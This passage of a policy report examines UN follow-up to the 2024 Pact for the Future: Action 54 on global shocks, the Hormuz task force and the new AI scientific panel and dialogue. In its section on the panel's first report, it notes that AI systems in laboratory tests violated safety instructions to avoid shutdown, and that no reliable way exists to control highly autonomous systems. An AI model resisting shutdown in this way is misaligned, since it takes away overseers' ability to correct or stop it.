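The Assembly carried the motion by 143 votes to 7, with 15 abstentions. The vote was on whether to consider the amendment, though people sometimes describe it as a vote on the amendment itself or on the Pact. A government could back the motion to save the Pact while fully supporting non-intervention. The seven votes against came from the six sponsors and Sudan. China, Pakistan, Cuba and Saudi Arabia abstained. Russia could not hold the like-minded group together. Of the group's 16 members, four voted against the motion, seven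 abstained, three (Egypt, Libya and Zimbabwe) voted for it, and two do not appear in the record.

Assembly President Philémon Yang then asked whether the Assembly wished to adopt the Pact, and it did so without a vote. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2024), a reporting service for UN conferences, mentions "a quick voting round" before the adoption, meaning the vote on the motion.

Member states adopted the Pact without a vote, but some did not accept all of it. Russia distanced itself from the consensus on the Pact and the Global Digital Compact, the annex on digital technology, objecting particularly to provisions on disarmament, NGOs and the UN human rights office. Argentina dissociated itself from the Pact and both annexes. Venezuela, Syria, Iran and Nicaragua recorded objections, and Hungary rejected language on migration. The United States joined the consensus on the understanding that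 the Pact created no legal rights or obligations. By then Action 54 contained little to object to, and no speaker in the October debate entered a reservation on it.

### The Declaration on Future Generations

In the Pact's second annex, the Declaration on Future Generations, governments commit to taking into account the interests of people not yet born when they make decisions on subjects from poverty and peace to the environment and technology. They promise to do this by making more use of data and forecasting, considering the long-term effects of policies, and coordinating long-term planning across government.

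These are political promises. The United Kingdom stressed in October that the Declaration cannot impose obligations or liability on anyone, and that nothing in it makes international law apply retrospectively. Governments may have been thinking of claims for past harm, such as damage from old emissions. Türkiye said it would interpret part of the text in line with its constitution, and that the opening of the section on actions allows this.

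The Netherlands and Jamaica led the negotiations, which were about as difficult as those on the Pact. IISD reports that by 16 August, several delegations had objected to 20 paragraphs of the third revision under the silence procedure. The co-facilitators circulated a final text on 9 September but acknowledged that several paragraphs still lacked consensus. Dennis Francis, then President of the Assembly, passed it to Yang to finish because the talks on the Pact could still affect its wording.

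Complaints made afterwards show some of what governments cut from the Declaration on Future Generations. Egypt regretted that negotiators had deleted all the language on nuclear disarmament. Canada and Australia regretted the absence of sexual and reproductive health and rights. Canada tried to partly make up for this by arguing that the Pact and its annexes form a single text, so the Pact's references to reproductive rights also cover future generations. Russia, which had distanced itself from the other two documents, supported the Declaration "in its entirety" and cited it as proof that consensus was possible.

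Guterres had also proposed a Special Envoy to speak for future generations. In the Declaration, states took note of the proposal but did not ask him to appoint anyone, which left the Secretary-General to decide whether to create the post and how to fund it. The Assembly is to hold a high-level meeting on the Declaration during its eighty-third session, which opens in September 2028, with a report from the Secretary-General on how far governments have carried it out. Leaders are due to review the Pact at the start of the same session.

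## After the Pact: talks on shocks and separate bodies for AI

Since September 2024 the UN has published very little about complex global shocks. On artificial intelligence, it has appointed a scientific panel and held a first global meeting of governments.

### What happened to Action 54

The Executive Office of the Secretary-General took on the request to "consider approaches" and planned to form an internal task team by 30 April 2025 and write a short "elements paper" by 30 June. The paper would map existing mechanisms, define some terms and include a plan for talking to governments. The Office marks both tasks as completed on the United Nations' *Action 54(a)* tracking page.

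Consultations with governments were due in the last quarter of 2025, but in January 2026 the tracking page still listed them as upcoming. Neither the elements paper nor any record of the consultations seems to be public, so it is unclear whether they took place, what officials proposed or how governments responded. The talks may have been delayed, or officials may have held them privately without updating the page.

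Later meetings weakly suggest that little came of it. In February 2026 Guy Ryder, the Under-Secretary-General for Policy, briefed governments on the parts of the Pact assigned to the UN system, and IISD's summary of the briefing contains nothing on shocks. On 14 July the Assembly held an informal meeting to take stock of the Pact. Amina Mohammed, the Deputy Secretary-General, told the meeting that countries had faced a pandemic, a war in Europe and a crisis in the Strait of Hormuz within six years, according to the automatic transcript from the United Nations (2026). She then reported progress on development lending, credit ratings, alternatives to gross domestic product and AI. She did not mention any new way of responding to such crises, although the meeting was an obvious place to announce one.

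An outside assessment, *Global Governance Innovation Report 2026* (Ponzio, Snyder and colleagues, 2026), scored Action 54 on four indicators, all of them amounts of money. For example, it counted the rise in Pandemic Fund grants from $547 million to $885 million as substantive progress. But governments had asked the Secretary-General to consider procedures, and none of the indicators measures that work.

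The same figures do show that less money is available for responding to a shock. Humanitarian funding fell from $37.13 billion in 2024 to $27.60 billion in 2025, when the UN estimated that $45.48 billion was needed.

### Budget cuts and a new Secretary-General

The UN's finances are also poor. Ponzio and colleagues report that member states owed about $1.57 billion in regular budget dues at the end of 2025, and that the 2026 budget cut some 2,900 posts. According to the United Nations, Guterres warned in January 2026 that if some countries kept failing to pay, governments would have to overhaul the UN's financial rules to prevent a "budget breakdown". His reform programme, UN80, is meant to help the organization do its work with less.

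A revived Emergency Platform could be harder to staff, because under the 2023 design agencies would have lent it most of its staff, and agencies that are losing posts have fewer people to lend. UN80 could help the idea a little, since one of its aims is to reduce overlapping mandates and a shared procedure is cheaper than another office. But a government that disliked the platform could cite the same aim against it.

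US policy is a further obstacle. The United States is the largest contributor to the regular budget, has left WHO, and voted against the UN's AI panel in 2026. It would probably not agree to give the Secretary-General standing authority over crises of every kind. The Assembly could outvote the United States, as it did on the panel, but that would not make the country attend or fund a platform.

Guterres's successor takes office on 1 January 2027. The contest was still open on 12 October, when *UN* (2026), an article by the global civil society alliance CIVICUS, described candidates playing down human rights so that powerful states would not block them. Such candidates have little reason to campaign for more discretion for the office. The new Secretary-General will inherit the request in Action 54 and could revive the consultations or let them lapse without breaching the Pact.

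Governments have set no specific test for Action 54 at the 2028 review of the Pact, so officials could report the team they formed and the paper they wrote as progress. The Secretary-General's office already measures progress this way, and by its count the UN system has met 53.2 per cent of its milestones under the Pact. The Stimson Center has proposed ten "flagship commitments" for governments to highlight in 2028, which include the AI panel and dialogue but not Action 54.

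### The Strait of Hormuz Task Force

Guterres did convene an ad hoc group in 2026. A war that began in the Middle East at the end of February disrupted shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, the outlet of the Persian Gulf. By July about five ships a day were passing through, down from nearly 130 before the war, according to Moreira da Silva in *It is time for a confidence-building Operational Mechanism*. Fertilizer prices had risen 25 to 30 per cent, and the World Food Programme estimated that almost 45 million people could fall into acute food insecurity.

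In March Guterres put Jorge Moreira da Silva, the head of UNOPS, the UN agency that manages projects for others, in charge of a task force with the UN's trade and development body, the International Maritime Organization and the International Chamber of Commerce. Its main job was to get fertilizer and its raw materials through the strait. The United Nations' *Note to Correspondents* announcing the task force cites earlier UN schemes for Yemen, the Black Sea and Gaza as models. It does not mention Action 54 or any mandate from the Assembly.

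The task force designed a scheme in which ships would register, the UN would verify and monitor them, and an arrangement in Oman would keep them clear of military operations. Moreira da Silva reported "overwhelming support" from the governments he had consulted. On 24 August, Guterres told reporters that everything was ready but that the scheme could start only if all the countries in the conflict accepted it (United Nations, *António Guterres (UN Secretary-General) on Upholding Navigational Rights and Freedoms*).

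The disruption probably qualifies as a complex global shock. In April, Guterres listed energy, transport, manufacturing and food markets among the sectors affected (*Secretary-General's remarks at Press Stakeout on the Middle East*), and importers everywhere face higher fuel and fertilizer prices. The war alone would not qualify under the distinction negotiators drew in August 2024, but its economic effects could.

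Like the Global Crisis Response Group of 2022, the task force is evidence against the need for standing authority. Guterres set it up within weeks without seeking anyone's approval. It then stalled because the warring parties had not consented, and no Assembly resolution could have secured their consent in advance. The case for a broader membership is stronger. Moreira da Silva noted that poor importers were also struggling with weak currencies and tight budgets, but neither the IMF nor the World Bank was among the task force's founding members. A platform on the 2023 model would have included lenders from the start, though they would still have decided for themselves whether to lend.

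### AI in the documents of 2021 to 2024

Guterres dealt with AI separately from the Emergency Platform almost from the beginning. In *Our Common Agenda* he proposed a Global Digital Compact that could promote the regulation of AI, among other things. He also listed autonomous weapons, alongside nuclear weapons and cyberwarfare, as strategic risks to reduce. His examples of future disasters included a technology gone wrong, so an AI disaster could have triggered the platform, but he did not single out AI.

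The 2023 brief's list of possible shocks also leaves out AI. The closest entry is on cyberspace and digital connectivity. Any other kind of AI failure would have had to count as a "black swan", an odd label for something people were already discussing widely by March 2023. The Advisory Board's chapter on digital technology, published a month later, was mainly about data.

In October 2023 Guterres appointed a separate group of experts, the High-level Advisory Body on AI. It recommended an international scientific panel, and Minkara, writing for the UN's information centre in Washington, says the present panel resulted directly from that recommendation. The experts were also concerned about who took part in decisions. According to a Fudan University account of how the UN's AI bodies arose, 118 countries were outside the influential AI governance processes.

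In the Pact, governments dealt with AI separately according to its use. In Action 27, which covers military AI, they agreed to press on with talks about lethal autonomous weapons and to keep assessing the risks and opportunities of AI in armed forces. They set no deadline and banned nothing, although in 2023 Guterres had asked for a binding ban by 2026 on weapons that work without human control. Actions 25 and 26, on nuclear weapons and other disarmament obligations, contain no promise to keep AI out of nuclear launch decisions.

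Objective 5 of the Global Digital Compact covers AI only in the "non-military domain". In it, governments committed to creating a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI governance, both within the UN, and left the details to a later negotiation.

### The panel and the dialogue

Spain and Costa Rica led that negotiation, and the Assembly adopted the result by consensus on 26 August 2025 as resolution 79/325. It created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, with 40 members serving three-year terms, and a dialogue that alternates between Geneva and New York. Under the resolution, the activities of both "do not refer to artificial intelligence for military purposes".

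The consensus did not extend to the appointments. On 12 February 2026 the Assembly voted 117 to 2 to appoint the 40 people Guterres had recommended, according to the United Nations. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The remaining 72 members did not vote. The Associated Press' *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026) reported strong US objections. According to Particle.news' *UN General Assembly Appoints 40-Member Scientific Panel on AI After Recorded Vote*, a summary by a news aggregator, the United States considered the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate, while Ukraine worried about the Russian nominee's links to state institutions.

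Developing countries were much more supportive. In the G77's *Statement on Behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (2026), Uruguay welcomed the panel's recommended members and stressed the need for regional and academic diversity. The United States, China and Germany each have two nationals on the panel, and no other country has more than one. The co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel laureate. Members serve in a personal capacity, so the US vote did not stop two Americans from taking part.

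The panel reviews existing research and publishes an annual report and shorter briefs on particular subjects. Its mandate is to be "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive", so it can describe what a safeguard does but cannot tell governments to adopt it. It also cannot order a company to hand over data or withdraw a product.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) published its first, preliminary report on 1 July 2026. The panel cited a finding that the length of certain software tasks AI systems can complete was doubling every four to seven months. It also reported that systems in laboratory tests had violated safety instructions in order to avoid being shut down, and that no reliable way yet exists to keep control over highly autonomous systems. The United States has about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China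 15 per cent. Most other governments, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models.

The panel also described an "evidence dilemma", in which good evidence of a harm may come too late to prevent it. This is close to Guterres's 2021 argument for preparing before anyone knows what the next crisis will be. The panel could not say how far AI raises the risk of an engineered pandemic, or whether existing governance measures work. Its members broadly agreed on the report but did not each have to endorse every point.

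Governments had five days to read it before the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. The ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, describes discussions on four groups of topics, based on the panel's findings. According to the United Nations (2026), the ITU, UNESCO, the UN's digital technology office and the Secretary-General's office share the secretariat, the next meeting is in New York in May 2027, and the panel's first comprehensive report is due the same year. A week after Geneva, at the Assembly's stocktaking meeting, some participants called for binding safeguards on AI, IISD reports. They can argue for such rules at the dialogue but would have to negotiate them elsewhere.

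### A worked case: an AI failure in sixty countries

Suppose banks, hospitals and ports in 60 countries use AI agents built on the same model, and a faulty update makes the agents behave erratically. Card payments fail for ten days, hospitals lose their drug-ordering systems, and food rots in shipping containers. About three billion people live in the affected countries.

This would very probably meet the Pact's definition, which applies regardless of cause. The harm is severe, reaches almost a third of countries and more than a third of humanity, and affects finance, health and food.

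Action 54 has no trigger, so meeting the definition would not start a response. The Secretary-General could assemble an ad hoc group, as Guterres did over Hormuz, and invite the ITU, WHO, the IMF, the worst-hit governments and the company that made the model, though the company could decline. He could also bring the matter to the Security Council under Article 99 if he thought it threatened peace, but the United States and China, whose companies develop almost all the leading general-purpose models, both have vetoes. The developer's engineers would be best placed to stop the failure, followed by the government with legal power over the developer.

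The scientific panel could explain afterwards what was known about such failures and perhaps issue a brief. It has no power to investigate or to demand the company's logs. The dialogue could discuss the failure at its next yearly meeting, which might be ten months away. Neither could coordinate hospitals or arrange emergency credit.

The ban on military subjects could also keep the panel and the dialogue from addressing a crisis just when governments most wanted independent advice. In the first days, it might be unclear whether the update was a mistake, a crime or an attack by another state's armed forces. If it looked like a military operation, both bodies would have to avoid it. A group convened by the Secretary-General could still address it, because the definition in Action 54 does not distinguish civilian from military causes.

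### One procedure or several

The AI case supports Guterres's argument for a single procedure, because people may not know the cause of a crisis for days, and hospitals need drugs and banks need cash whatever the cause is. On a related point, the Stimson Center says of the UN as a whole that crises are now too interconnected for "fragmented, deadlocked, or reactive approaches". A single procedure would also be cheaper than a separate emergency arrangement for every technology.

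The argument for separate regimes is that they draw on specialists and prepare before a crisis. The Advisory Board mostly took this approach in 2023, and the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI gives a good reason to take it with AI: evaluators have to test the whole system in use, including its tools, users and surroundings, and not just the model. A roster of generalists could not do that in an emergency. WHO's members also chose a separate regime for pandemics. In May 2025 they adopted a Pandemic Agreement that will bind the countries that ratify it, but they left an annex on sharing pathogens and vaccines for later.

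Separate bodies have also been easier to agree on. Governments negotiated the AI panel's terms of reference before the Assembly appointed its members, whereas Guterres had proposed the reverse order for the Emergency Platform. The panel also affects national sovereignty much less, since it only writes reports. Its success is therefore weak evidence that governments would accept a separate regime with real powers over AI, and the US vote suggests that at least one important government would not.

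Separate bodies for AI also have drawbacks. The panel counted more than 40 types of AI governance instrument and found them fragmented, mostly confined to companies and rarely tested to see whether they work. Another specialized body might add to the fragmentation. The UN's AI bodies study and discuss the technology but do not respond to emergencies, so they cannot replace the Emergency Platform that Guterres proposed in 2021.

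The two approaches could be combined, with specialists studying AI between crises and a general procedure bringing them together with health, food and finance officials during one. Much of this needs no new authority. Under Action 54, the Secretary-General could already agree on emergency contacts with the leading AI developers and the governments that regulate them, and hold an exercise based on a case like the one above. The panel has called a UN-based platform "one promising option" for regular talks between developers, governments and scientists. It had ordinary dialogue in mind, but the talks would at least give the Secretary-General people to contact in an emergency.
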